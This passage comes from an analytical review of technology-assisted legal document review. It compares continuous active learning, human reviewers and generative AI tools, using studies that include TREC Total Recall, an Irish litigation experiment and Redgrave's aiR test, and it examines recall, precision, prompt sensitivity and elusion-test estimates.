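| Majority of three other assessors | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Losey's team's judgments, adjusted for early reading | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The baseline's lead over Losey's team is significant only in the second row. On balance, the baseline did at least as well as five experienced searchers, and none of the four comparisons shows that the searchers did better. Grossman and colleagues had expected the best human-steered runs to win easily, as such runs had in earlier TREC exercises.

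Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The coordinators were testing their own program, and Losey's team wanted to sell its method. The human-steered teams also used their own software, so the tools differed as well as the operators.

The conditions also favored automation. Each topic came with a description of a sentence or two, and the server's judgments were authoritative and instant. Losey and colleagues skipped or shortened several steps they would normally take in a lawsuit, including spending hours working out with other lawyers what a request covers. They considered the topics easier than most legal searches. On the easiest ones, keyword searches found nearly everything and the classifier served mainly as a check.

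### Calling a halt

The teams differed much more in when they chose to stop. The organizers asked each one to say when further searching was no longer worth the effort. The baseline had a fixed rule to stop once the number of irrelevant documents exceeded half the number of relevant ones by more than 1,000. By then its recall was about 95%, compared with about 75% for the two human-steered teams.

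Losey's team had better precision at its stopping point, 57% against the baseline's 25%, and a better average F1, 58% against 37%. These differences largely reflect when each side stopped, though the team cites them as evidence of a superior method. On the Bacardi topic, the baseline's stopping rule made it collect more than 1,000 irrelevant documents after it had found all 38 relevant ones, so its precision was 3%. A lawyer would have stopped much sooner. On other topics the lawyers stopped too soon, at least by the official judgments.

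Pickens, Gricks and colleagues admit in *An Exploration of Total Recall with Multiple Manual Seedings* that Catalyst's team wrote its stopping rule in about half an hour. The rule was supposed to stop the search when relevant documents became scarce, but it ignored the order in which stretches with many or few relevant documents appeared. As a result, it stopped the search on bottled water just as relevant documents were becoming more common.

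### Four people choose where to start

Catalyst used the track to test whether an expert needs to choose the documents the classifier first learns from. For every topic, two people each wrote a single query without looking at any documents, and the program took the first 25 results. Two others could run several queries but had to stop after reading about 25 documents. The four people, only one of whom was a practicing search expert, rotated between the two methods. The researchers then ran the same CAL process from each of the 136 starting points.

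In 132 cases, the review reached high recall with about the same effort as others on the same topic. On the topic of the politician Newt Gingrich, the best and worst starts were 68 documents apart, in a collection of 290,000. Three of the four poor starts came from single queries. On average, though, starting with several queries was slightly better on five topics, starting with a single query was slightly better on five others, and the rest showed little difference. Pickens and colleagues judged this by eye from the recall curves, without a statistical test.

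This experiment isolates the operator's effect better than the contest between teams does, because the software and the protocol stayed the same. It also suggests that differences in the software probably caused most of the 0.20 gap by which Catalyst trailed the baseline in the official scores, since both kept training on top-ranked documents and the choice of starting documents hardly mattered.

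Catalyst's team offered another possible explanation for the gap. Its program may have found relevant documents that the official assessors never read, and the track counted all unread documents as irrelevant. Cormack checked this by judging a sample of 340 of the documents Catalyst submitted, without knowing which ones the assessors had read. About 10% of the unread documents were relevant, compared with 79% of those the assessors had read, so the unread documents can explain only a small part of the gap.

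### Seven groups with the same instructions

The server in the Total Recall Track always gave the same answer about a given document, but human reviewers often disagree. Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* analyses a test by a company that was choosing a document-review provider. Five providers and the company's outside law firm coded the same 28,000 documents, and the company intended to use the law firm's answers as the standard. The results were inconclusive, so the company brought in a second law firm, whose answers did not settle the matter either.

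All seven groups received the same manual and about three hours of training on the case. They judged each email and its attachments as one unit, and 12,130 units remained after the researchers removed some with technical or coding errors. The groups were unanimous on only 43% of the units, agreeing that 9% were responsive and 34% were not. On average, a pair of groups agreed on 75% of the units. The strictest group marked 23% of the units as responsive, and the most generous marked 54%.

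Part of the disagreement was about how broadly to define "responsive". The published totals and agreement rates imply that the most generous group accepted about 93% of the units the strictest group had marked as responsive, and thousands more. The generous group's recall would be 93% if the strict group were the standard, and the strict group's recall would be 39% if the generous group were.

But the groups also disagreed about which documents were relevant at all. The two strictest marked 2,799 and 3,288 units as responsive, but only about 1,850 units were marked by both. Barnett and Godjevac, who worked for the software company Autonomy, recommend leaving the clear cases to software and the ambiguous ones to people, though their data don't test this.

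Better management can make reviewers more consistent. In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, a group of lawyers and consultants, criticize the 2011 comparison that made technology-assisted review look better than manual review. Some of the manual reviewers in that study were volunteer law students, and the researchers used only their first-pass judgments. Keeling and colleagues cite a reanalysis by the information scientist William Webber. He dropped reviewers whose share of documents judged relevant was far from the median and gave their work to more reliable reviewers. The manual results generally improved on every topic except one, where the reviewers had already performed well.

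The training protocol can influence reviewers too. According to *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, people were more likely to judge a document relevant when they saw it among random or uncertain documents than among top-ranked ones (0.54 against 0.42). Changing the protocol may therefore also change the judgments the classifier learns from.

### How much the classifier suffers

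Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, trained classifiers on relevance judgments by people other than the person whose view counted, then tested the classifiers against that person's judgments. On average, a reader had to go 25% further down the ranking to find as many relevant documents as when that person had done the training. The mismatch harmed the classifiers' yes-or-no decisions more than their rankings.

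That difference makes sense if much of the disagreement is about how relevant a document must be to count as responsive. A strict reviewer and a generous one may agree on which documents are most relevant, and a classifier trained by either could rank them well, but the two classifiers would set different cut-offs. Inexpert trainers should therefore do less harm in a workflow that uses the ranking only to decide what people read next than in one where the software makes the final decision.

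The test used news articles with fairly simple issues, according to e-Discovery Team's *predictive coding software* page. In a comment on e-Discovery Team's *Less Is More* (2013), Webber warned that the data were not very representative of legal work. Webber also said that cheaper trainers might still save money. If the same person trains the classifier and reads the documents it finds, a non-expert who has to read 25% more documents still costs less than an expert who charges more than 1.25 times as much per document. The gap in lawyers' rates is often much wider than that, but the cheaper reviewer would then also make the final decisions.

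In a similar comparison from the Total Recall Track, Grossman and colleagues used the judgments of Losey's team as the standard. The baseline scored 0.79 after training on the team's judgments and 0.74 after training on the official ones, so training on someone else's idea of relevance lowered its score by five points. The drop might have been larger if the two sets of judgments had been less similar, since they overlapped more than those of independent experts usually do.

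Other researchers found smaller effects. In another comment on Losey's post, Cormack cited two workshop papers and a study by Jeremy Pickens of Catalyst on the impact of training errors, which he summed up as "not much". Catalyst also trained its software on deliberately wrong judgments and reported better results than manual review. e-Discovery Team expressed disbelief because Losey holds that a classifier trained on garbage will produce garbage. Cormack and Grossman's experiment with training protocols gives some support to the view that training errors matter little. In Matter A, CAL did well even though most of the documents that reviewers had marked as responsive were not responsive.

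The kind of error probably matters more than the number of errors. Scattered mistakes can partly cancel out when a classifier learns from thousands of judgments, but repeatedly missing the same kind of document doesn't. With uncertainty sampling, Silcock and Löwe's biased seed set did lasting harm even though none of its labels were wrong. An expert who knows all the forms relevant documents can take may therefore be more useful than one who makes fewer mistakes.

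Lawyers' advice has moved toward relying less on experts. *The 2019 EDRM TAR Guidelines* (Baksa, 2019) reports that industry guidelines still call for a subject expert to check reviewers' accuracy and help train the software, but state that newer technology can reduce the expert's workload.

### Who makes the final call

Many lawyers have people read what the classifier selected before handing it over. Keeling and colleagues tested this step in a real case with more than 10 million documents. They set the classifier's cut-off to reach an estimated 75% recall. First-level reviewers read the documents above the cut-off and rejected those they considered non-responsive. Subject experts then reread a random sample of 1,602 of the documents above the cut-off, without seeing the reviewers' decisions. The reviewers had accepted 1,384 of these and rejected 218, and the experts considered 57 of the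 rejected documents responsive.

Keeling and colleagues claimed that the reviewers raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% while lowering recall by 2.67 points. But precision depends on how many of the 1,384 accepted documents were responsive, and they did not publish the experts' judgments on those documents. The 57 wrongly rejected documents are 3.56% of the sample, and subtracting that from 100% gives 96.44%, which matches the claimed precision. Wrong rejections lower recall, but their number doesn't show how many of the accepted documents were responsive.

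Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, pointed out the error and estimated the missing figures. If the classifier's precision was 80.69%, about 1,293 of the sampled documents were responsive. The reviewers had rejected 57 of these, so they had accepted 1,236, and 1,236 ÷ 1,384 is about 89.3%. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, acknowledged the mistake and released the missing judgments, which gave a lower figure still:

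| Figures | Precision, classifier alone | Precision, after reviewers | Recall, classifier alone | Recall, after reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 80.69% | 96.4% | 75% | 72.33% |
| Critics' estimate | 80.69% | 89.3% | 75% | 71.69% |
| Corrected | 77.84% | 85.98% | 75% | 71.57% |

On the corrected figures, the reviewers removed 45% of the non-responsive documents they read and 5% of the responsive ones, or roughly one responsive document for every three non-responsive ones. F1 rose from 76.4% to 78.2%.

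After the correction, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the gain in precision was worth the loss of recall. Grossman and Cormack called it an "unremarkable conclusion" that human review after the classifier trades recall for precision. They quoted the 2020 article's own statement that recall matters more to lawyers, regulators and courts. Keeling and colleagues replied that the reviewers had kept hundreds of thousands of non-responsive documents, some possibly confidential, out of the other side's hands. That benefits the responding party, but the review also leaves the requesting party with fewer responsive documents.

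Keeling and colleagues added that recall for the whole production was much higher, at 92.7%. They attribute this partly to a rule that required the party to produce attachments and related emails even if they scored below the cut-off, and partly to differences between their samples. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the reviewers' work. It also appears to count as missed only the responsive documents that never reached the reviewers, in which case those the reviewers wrongly rejected count as found.

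The critics also objected to the claim that the study reaffirmed "the superiority of human attorneys", a phrase from the 2020 article's title. Both processes the study compared used a classifier, and neither had people read the whole collection. Keeling and colleagues answered that they had never claimed to prove the absolute superiority of human review, only to show that human reviewers can improve a production.

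The reviewers' final decisions lowered recall by about three points in Keeling and colleagues' study, while those of the contract reviewers in Redgrave's test lowered it by around 30. Keeling and colleagues had subject experts write the review protocol and check the reviewers' work, which may explain some of the difference. Differences in the documents, or in how the experts who judged the results understood relevance, may also have contributed. Redgrave's sample was small. Even so, a party can't assume that a human check will lower recall by only a few points.

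### What the Oracle study released

A 2013 study by the Electronic Discovery Institute and the software company Oracle could have shown how much the choice of provider matters. Participants reviewed documents from a real lawsuit, and the organizers compared their results with the original review by Oracle's outside lawyers. The main published finding was that more expensive providers did not consistently rank higher for accuracy.

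The organizers released little else, and they kept the participants anonymous. Readers can't match each participant's results to its software, staffing and methods, so they can't tell whether the accurate participants had better tools, operators or reviewers. The published results therefore don't establish how much the humans contributed, though a trade article about the study was headlined "Humans Are Still Essential in E-Discovery".

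The standard for judging the reviewers was also uncertain. Losey hoped the data would show whether a few experts train a classifier better than many ordinary reviewers do. Pickens replied that contract attorneys had taken part in the original review, so the study might be using ordinary reviewers' judgments to decide whether ordinary reviewers were reliable. Losey answered that the contract attorneys might not have made the final decisions, but neither of them knew who had.

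### Which skills a protocol can replace

Skill may matter most where the protocol leaves choices open, and a fixed protocol may be able to replace much of it. The automatic baseline supports the second claim, because it had no operator and found relevant documents at least as efficiently as the experts did.

In Catalyst's experiment, the people who chose the starting documents had plenty of freedom, but a poor choice seldom did lasting harm because each new batch of judgments could correct the classifier. A starting set can still be too poor to recover from, as Cormack and Grossman's random seed set for Matter 203 was. Open choices seem to matter most when nothing later in the review corrects them. Examples are the decision to stop the review and the final decision on a document, since the other side never sees a document that a reviewer wrongly withholds.

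Skill can also replace a training protocol. In the 2011 comparison, H5 succeeded using expert-written queries instead of machine learning. But a fixed protocol is easier to repeat with different staff.

Protocols are least able to replace judgment about what counts as responsive. Barnett and Godjevac's seven groups had the same manual and training, yet one marked more than twice as many documents responsive as another. Quality checks can help reviewers agree, but someone has to decide which view they should adopt, and even that person can have second thoughts. When Grossman was the senior lawyer for a TREC topic, Cormack questioned ten of Grossman's rulings. After rereading the documents, Grossman reversed three rulings and called two arguable. Cormack had picked especially controversial documents, so the usual rate is probably much lower.

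Generative AI may make the operator's skill matter more again. Pickens, who now works for the legal services company Elevate, argues that many reviews with generative AI return to older methods (Elevate, 2026). People read some documents, write a prompt, and apply it unchanged to the whole collection. If nobody revises the prompt as results come in, the review lacks the repeated correction that overcame most of Catalyst's poor starts, and a badly written prompt could miss the same kinds of documents throughout.

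## What happens when the tool changes and the people stay

A study measuring what software contributes to a review should have the same people review the same documents twice, with a different tool each time, but few clients would pay for that. One such comparison took place during an Irish lawsuit of about $1 billion over a failed insurer's accounts. A later test of generative AI changed both the people and the tool, so its results are harder to interpret.

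### Ten barristers and two tools

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, describes the Irish experiment. It used 169,000 of the more than 300 million documents in the case. The opposing party had made 55 overlapping requests, which the researchers merged into ten. Ten experienced barristers did the review at commercial rates.

One tool was the continuous active learning (CAL) program that had been the automatic baseline at TREC. The other, from an unnamed leading e-discovery provider, also kept learning throughout the review. For each request, experts at the law firm chose a seed set of at least five responsive and five non-responsive documents.

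The barristers worked in pairs, and each pair took one odd-numbered and one even-numbered request. They reviewed the odd-numbered requests with CAL and the even-numbered ones with the provider's tool, then swapped tools and reviewed every request again. A review ended when fewer than 5% of the documents were responsive in three consecutive batches of 200. To measure recall, an independent reviewer who had not seen the barristers' decisions reviewed samples of the documents found with both tools, with only one, or with neither.

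The researchers could measure recall on six requests. Cost is the average amount spent on reviewers for each relevant document found.

| Request | Recall, CAL | Recall, provider | Precision, CAL | Precision, provider | Documents read, CAL | Documents read, provider | Cost, CAL | Cost, provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 58% | 38% | 33,200 | 34,700 | €3.37 | €5.67 |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | 66% | 41% | 43,200 | 47,600 | €2.93 | €4.81 |
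| 4 | 56% | 54% | 30% | 17% | 4,900 | 8,890 | €8.15 | €11.34 |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 48% | 12% | 4,000 | 2,920 | €5.49 | €20.15 |
| 7 | 59% | 42% | 54% | 19% | 4,700 | 9,030 | €3.91 | €10.84 |
| 9 | 93% | 55% | 55% | 23% | 4,400 | 4,700 | €3.81 | €8.08 |

CAL had higher recall in all six comparisons, averaging 76% compared with 52% for the other tool, and the barristers read about 12% fewer documents with it. If the tools were equally good, one of them would have higher recall in all six only about 3% of the time. An elusion test, the check the provider recommends, gave much higher recall estimates for the provider's tool on most of these requests.

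The other four requests have no recall figures because the parties settled the case before the researchers had finished. On three of them, the barristers had to abandon the CAL review when at least 89% of the documents they had read were responsive. This makes CAL's precision and cost look better than they would have in a full review, since the barristers had read only the top of its ranking. But excluding those three requests has little effect on the overall cost comparison. CAL's average cost per relevant document was 44% of the provider's over all ten requests and 43% without those three.

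The settlement also left the order of the reviews unbalanced, with the barristers using CAL first on five of the six measured requests. By the second review they knew the request and some of the documents, which should have helped the provider's tool, but they may also have been less careful. On the sixth, request 4, they used the provider's tool first, and CAL's lead in recall was only two points, but one request is too few to show that order mattered. They also used the provider's tool first on request 8 and finished both reviews. CAL found more than five times as many responsive documents on that request, for about 12% more reading, so order is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

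Grossman and Cormack, who invented CAL, are two of the paper's five authors. The team also wanted to convince the court that CAL would do no worse than the provider's tool, which the opposing party was using. The paper calls CAL's recall "significantly superior" but gives no confidence intervals. A confidentiality clause in the settlement prevents the release of the documents.

### The protocol inside the product

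O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm can have a profound effect on a review, but the tools differed in more than their algorithms. CAL always served the highest-ranked documents. The provider's tool filled 70% of its queue with the highest-ranked documents, 20% with documents that had middling scores, and 10% with random documents. It also came with a training protocol that mixed relevance feedback, uncertainty sampling and random selection.

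The provider used this mixture to train the classifier on more kinds of relevant document. The idea is reasonable, since Silcock and Löwe's work on biased seed sets suggests that a classifier trained only on the documents it ranks highest can miss whole categories. In the Irish case, the mixture required a lot of extra reading, and there is no sign that it improved recall.

By a rough calculation, this extra reading could explain more than half the gap in precision on requests 1, 3 and 4, but less than a third of it on requests 5, 7 and 9. If none of the extra 30% were responsive, removing them would raise the provider's precision on request 1 from 38% to 54%, close to CAL's 58%. On request 5, it would rise only from 12% to 17%, against CAL's 48%. Some of the extra documents were probably responsive, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

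The mixed queue may also have triggered the stopping rule earlier. The threshold was ten responsive documents in a batch of 200. All 200 documents in a CAL batch were top-ranked, so the threshold was 5% of them. Only 140 were top-ranked in each of the provider's batches, so if all the responsive documents were among those, the review could stop when about 7% of the top-ranked documents were still responsive. Some of the provider's lower recall may therefore come from applying the same rule to a different queue.

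The type of algorithm probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The provider used a support vector machine and CAL used logistic regression, but Cormack and Grossman's earlier experiments gave similar results with both. Their improved version of CAL, AutoTAR, also uses a support vector machine. The provider's settings and the text features it gave the classifier could be responsible, but they are secret. The mixed queue could also be responsible, if its documents were less useful for training the classifier than top-ranked ones would have been.

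After the experiment, the provider changed the product so that users could remove the extra 30%. O'Halloran and colleagues expected this to reduce reading but could not predict its effect on recall. The mixed queue was part of the tool when the barristers used it, but whether to keep it is now a workflow decision.

### A prompt in place of a seed set

Generative AI tools blur the line in another way, because a prompt takes the place of training documents. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria*, from the manual for the company's generative tool, aiR, recommends the following procedure:

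1. Describe the case and what makes a document relevant, then run the tool on 50 test documents, some relevant and some not.
2. Compare the results with people's decisions and look for reasons for the differences, such as an acronym that the instructions don't define.
3. Revise the instructions and repeat until the results reasonably match.
4. Test the instructions on 50 more documents, keep revising and adding documents until the results are satisfactory, and then run the tool on a larger set.

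The test documents serve the same purpose as a seed set, but a person has to learn from them. In CAL, the algorithm adjusts its scores after people judge each batch. With a generative tool, someone has to notice a mistake, work out its cause and put the correction into words. Because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text, a hundred test documents may be enough where a classifier would need thousands. But a prompt includes only what its author thought of, so it can leave out a pattern that a classifier could have picked up without any reviewer noticing it.

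Relativity's manual also recommends a short prompt, with 5 to 10 sentences for the relevance criteria. It advises against pasting in the opposing party's request, because requests are often too long and complex to give good results. In a hypothetical case described by ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, lawyers defending a healthcare staffing company against a fraud claim start with a prompt that only repeats the request. When they test it, they find gaps. For instance, the prompt doesn't explain why an email quietly encouraging an employee named Marcus Chen might matter.

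Repeatedly revising a prompt can make it fit the test documents without capturing the general idea, a problem familiar from machine learning. In a project described in EDRM's *Case Study* (2025), an expert chose 10 to 15 example documents for each issue, which the team used to refine its prompts. According to eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025), this took four rounds, with senior attorneys explaining the tool's mistakes. The team then used a second set to check whether the prompts had captured the concept or only the examples, and a third to see how they would perform in practice. Elevate reports that Pickens likewise warns that lawyers using generative AI still need to avoid training on test data.

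### Redgrave's headline figures

Redgrave's 2026 study compared aiR with Relativity's older machine-learning tool and a team of contract reviewers. A document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that a company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. *Results Are In*, an article by Keeling, the Redgrave partner who led the study, reports that the aiR review took about 18 hours of attorney time, while the other review took 24 people about 1,123 hours. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, the report's download page, advertises a 98% reduction in review hours.

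An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents to provide the standard for both reviews. The published percentages imply the following counts in that sample:

| Review | Selected | Responsive among them | Responsive missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 224 | 64 | 9 | 87.7% | 28.6% | 43% |
| Older tool and reviewers | 120 | 47 | 26 | 64.4% | 39.2% | 49% |

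The generative tool had higher recall than the older workflow but a lower F1. It scored higher on F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision, at 62% against 57%. In the sample, it selected 17 more responsive documents but also 87 more non-responsive ones, about five for each extra responsive document.

Keeling argues that selecting documents more broadly is often worthwhile in high-stakes cases, and says the drawback is that people have more documents to read. But the 18 hours don't include that reading. The generative tool selected about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents. If the contract reviewers spent their 1,123 hours on the 34,409 documents that the older tool selected, they took about two minutes per document. At that pace, reading the generative tool's selection would take about another 330 hours, which would reduce the total time saved from 98% to about 69%. The reviewers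 would also have rejected some responsive documents, so recall would have fallen too.

Keeling also attributes the low precision of both reviews partly to the rarity of responsive documents, which made up 7.3% of the sample. The arithmetic supports this. The generative tool wrongly selected about 17% of the non-responsive documents. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 63% if 25% of the documents were responsive, and about 5% if only 1% were. Redgrave's documents were not chosen at random from the archive of 1.4 million, so responsive documents may be rarer in the rest, which would make precision lower there.

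Cormack and Grossman doubt that rarity explains the low precision. They point out that assisted reviews in the 2009 TREC exercise achieved precision of 67% to 88% on topics where no more than 1.5% of the documents were relevant. Those topics may have been easier to judge than a legal test of reckless disregard, but the results show that precision can be high even when relevant documents are rare.

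### Why the two results can't be compared directly

In their October 2026 reanalysis, Cormack and Grossman give three reasons for rejecting the comparison of 88% with 64%. One is that the reviews differed in who had the final say, and this difference accounted for the generative tool's lead. They call a review "filtered" if people can reject what the software selects, and "unfiltered" if the software's selection stands.

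The filtered comparison can't show much about the tools, though. Cormack and Grossman say that 64% was the highest recall possible with the contract reviewers. The older tool reached 64%, so even a perfect tool could not have achieved higher recall.

The older tool's higher recall in the unfiltered comparison doesn't show that it is better either, since it selected more than three times as many documents. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the generative tool can beat the older one when both select the same number of documents, and conclude only that it did not do so at the cut-offs the two reviews used.

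Their second objection is that the people involved disagreed about which documents were responsive. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the contract reviewers had accepted. Cormack and Grossman measure such disagreement by overlap, the number of documents that both sides call responsive divided by the number that at least one side calls responsive. The expert's overlap with the contract reviewers was 0.32. In earlier studies, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35, so this disagreement was normal. A tool could therefore score well simply because the person who wrote its prompt agreed with the expert.

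After reading the generative tool's explanations for 151 documents that only the tool had considered responsive, the expert also changed their mind and accepted ten of the documents as responsive. Six more became borderline, according to *Gen AI TAR*, legal technology writer Cameron's analysis of the study. Cameron notes that no second expert checked whether the tool's explanations were right or merely persuasive. The expert did not reread any documents that the tool had rejected, so the exercise could only make the tool look better. However, Redgrave used the expert's original decisions for its headline figures.

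Cormack and Grossman also object to the cut-off. The generative tool sorts documents into categories, and it reached 88% recall only by counting documents labelled "marginal", and even those marked as errors, as responsive. Counting only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents gave an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, compared with 0.28 for the broader interpretation. Choosing between the two is a workflow decision that affects recall and precision without changing the tool's output. A tool that ranks documents by score gives lawyers many more cut-offs to choose from.

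S-CAL, the variant of CAL trained on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' judgments, roughly matched the generative tool at both cut-offs. Its judgments overlapped with the expert's slightly more than the reviewers' own did (0.36 against 0.32). This could happen if some of the reviewers' mistakes were random and cancelled out in training. Training and running the classifier took eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after up to an hour of converting the documents into numbers.

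But the people still had to judge 2,000 documents. At two minutes each, that would take about 65 hours, more than three times as long as the attorney work for the generative tool. Contract reviewers may charge less per hour, but Relativity did not tell Cormack and Grossman what it would charge for aiR use beyond the customer's allowance. So neither study establishes which method is cheaper.

S-CAL also did better than Relativity's older tool over most of the range, although both are machine-learning programs that learned from the same reviewers' judgments. This is evidence that the tool matters. The difference could come from S-CAL's algorithm or from how it chooses training documents, because the two tools differ in both.

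Both sides have interests in the result. Cormack and Grossman invented both S-CAL and CAL. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) calls the company a neutral participant that helped establish the study's baseline, then says the study validates generative review as "defensible". Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data and helped them understand it, but does not appear to have published a reply to their criticism.

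The two sides may disagree less than their headlines suggest. Keeling says that the study is not a universal benchmark and that quality depends on the documents, the workflow and the people overseeing it. Cameron reports that Redgrave's working paper attributes the 64% to that team and set-up, not to active learning in general. The team had checked the documents it set aside and estimated recall at 100%. According to Elevate (2026), Pickens said of the study in August 2026 that whether a result is defensible depends more on sampling and validation than on the choice of technology.

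The opioid litigation received enormous publicity, so the language model may have been trained on more text about it than about an ordinary dispute. Cormack and Grossman warn that the results may not apply to less famous cases.

### How much depends on the prompt and its author

Researchers who study search engines have tested prompts more systematically than lawyers have. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) gave 15 researchers and 15 language models the same guidelines and asked them to write prompts for judging whether a passage answers a search query. They then ran the 12 usable prompts from each group on three models.

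The table shows average agreement with human assessors on yes-or-no judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model making the judgments | Prompts by people | Prompts by language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.270 | 0.434 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.243 | 0.405 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.167 | 0.303 |

Switching from human-written to model-written prompts raised agreement by 0.14 to 0.16. Switching models while keeping the same group of prompts changed it by at most 0.13. The people who wrote prompts had all published research on search and worked with language models, but their prompts still varied widely in quality. With GPT-4o, the standard deviation was about 0.31 for prompts by people and 0.05 for those by models.

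Arabzadeh and Clarke say that yes-or-no judgments were among the least sensitive to the prompt, but their figures for human-written prompts show the reverse. When GPT-4o graded passages on a four-point scale, its average agreement with people was the same for human-written and model-written prompts and hardly varied from prompt to prompt. The two smaller models agreed with people only slightly more than chance on that task, so the advantage of model-written prompts doesn't extend to every kind of judgment.

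Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested what a prompt needs to contain in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*. They had language models turn short queries into detailed descriptions of what counts as relevant, then used those descriptions to judge documents. On a collection of news articles and other documents, agreement for one model was 0.31 when the description came from the query alone. Adding one relevant and one irrelevant document as examples raised it to 0.42, and five of each raised it only to 0.44. The original human-written descriptions gave 0.56.

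This is close to a direct test of whether a prompt can replace a seed set. A couple of judged documents helped a lot and further ones added little, but they did not make up for the lack of a person's explanation of what they wanted. For at least some topics, the people who wrote the descriptions also judged the documents, so the descriptions probably reflected their own views of relevance.

Detailed instructions also led the models to mark fewer documents as relevant. Across two other collections, four models marked 63% to 71% of the documents as relevant when given only the query, and 51% to 60% when given a full description. The human assessors had accepted only 32% to 44%, so the models still accepted too many even with good instructions.

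Keller and colleagues also found strong evidence that the tool matters. With one model, agreement ranged from almost zero to 0.6 depending on how they produced the description, but the lowest scores came from descriptions based only on irrelevant documents, and no lawyer would write a prompt that way. Among descriptions that took the query into account, the choice of judging model explained 77.6% of the variation in agreement on the news collection. But the best model on that collection was the worst on the other two, so a buyer can't rely on a tool's ranking from one set of documents.

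Screening research papers for inclusion in a review resembles legal review more closely, because people apply written criteria to a large collection in which few items qualify. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared eight newer models with seven older ones on such tasks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, average performance rose only from 0.347 to 0.365. Performance varied more between reviews than between models. Rewriting unclear criteria improved recall slightly and had a modest effect overall.

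Other researchers found larger effects. Huotala and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which optimizing the prompt raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%, depending on the model. The study used the 100 papers on which models disagreed most, so the gains would probably be smaller on a typical collection. Another 2026 study tried 515 prompts and found that including the selection criteria and the title of the planned review improved the results substantially. Prompt wording seems to matter most when the prompt leaves out information the model needs. Once the prompt includes the essentials, refining it further may improve results less than changing the model.

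None of these experiments used lawyers' prompts on legal documents. The archive behind Redgrave's study is public, so several lawyers could write prompts for the same request and compare the results. But Redgrave has kept its prompts and its method for developing them confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the generative tool's 88% recall depended on who wrote the prompts.

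## Deciding when to stop and estimating what was missed

Redgrave's contract reviewers estimated their recall at 100%, but it was 64% when measured against the expert's judgments. Such a gap can arise in any review that ends before people have read the whole collection, since it requires a decision about when to stop and an estimate of what the unread documents contain.

### The elusion test

The most common check is the elusion test. A lawyer reads a random sample of the documents that nobody has read, and the share that turns out to be responsive is the elusion rate. The estimate of recall is then:

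Recall = documents found ÷ (documents found + elusion rate × unread documents)

Suppose reviewers mark 9,000 documents as responsive and leave 100,000 unread. A lawyer samples 1,500 of the unread documents and finds 15 responsive ones, an elusion rate of 1%. About 1,000 responsive documents therefore remain, and recall is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 85% to 94%.

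The elusion rate means little without the size of the unread pile. If reviewers had left a million documents unread, the same 1% would mean 10,000 missed documents and a recall of 47%.

The interval also does not account for mistakes in marking documents. If the lawyer overlooked half of the responsive documents in the sample, the true elusion rate is 2% and recall is 82%. If a fifth of the 9,000 documents were also wrongly marked responsive, the review found only 7,200 responsive documents, and recall is 7,200 ÷ 9,200, or 78%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the wrong number without revealing either error. The formula also leaves out responsive documents that reviewers read and rejected. With 1,100 of those, recall would be 7,200 ÷ 10,300, or 70%.

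Practitioners often choose the sample size by habit. O'Halloran and colleagues call 2,395 documents typical and pair that number with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the usual formula, 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.025², gives about 1,540 documents for that margin. A sample of about 2,400 corresponds to a margin of 2 points. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) give that pairing in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* and remark on the field's "odd fixation on the number 2399". Either margin applies to the elusion rate, not to recall. Both assume a rate near 50%, where the margin is widest, and real elusion rates are far lower. But with a million unread documents, an error of even half a point is 5,000 documents.

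### The same sample, read twice

The Irish experiment with two review tools also evaluated the elusion test. For the provider's tool, the barristers who had done the review read an elusion sample, and an independent reader then judged the same sample. The researchers compared both results with the recall estimate from a blind sample, which included documents the barristers had already judged.

| Request | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reader | Blind sample |
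|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

On five of the six requests, the original reviewers' elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 points higher than the blind sample did. On request 4, it was 14 points lower.

O'Halloran and colleagues attribute part of the gap to reviewers knowing that the review is nearly over and that they aren't supposed to find anything. The independent reader's results suggest that this was not the main cause, since recall averaged about 70% over the six requests with either reader, compared with 52% for the blind sample. More of the gap probably comes from the elusion formula, which treats every document marked responsive as correct and ignores those that reviewers wrongly rejected.

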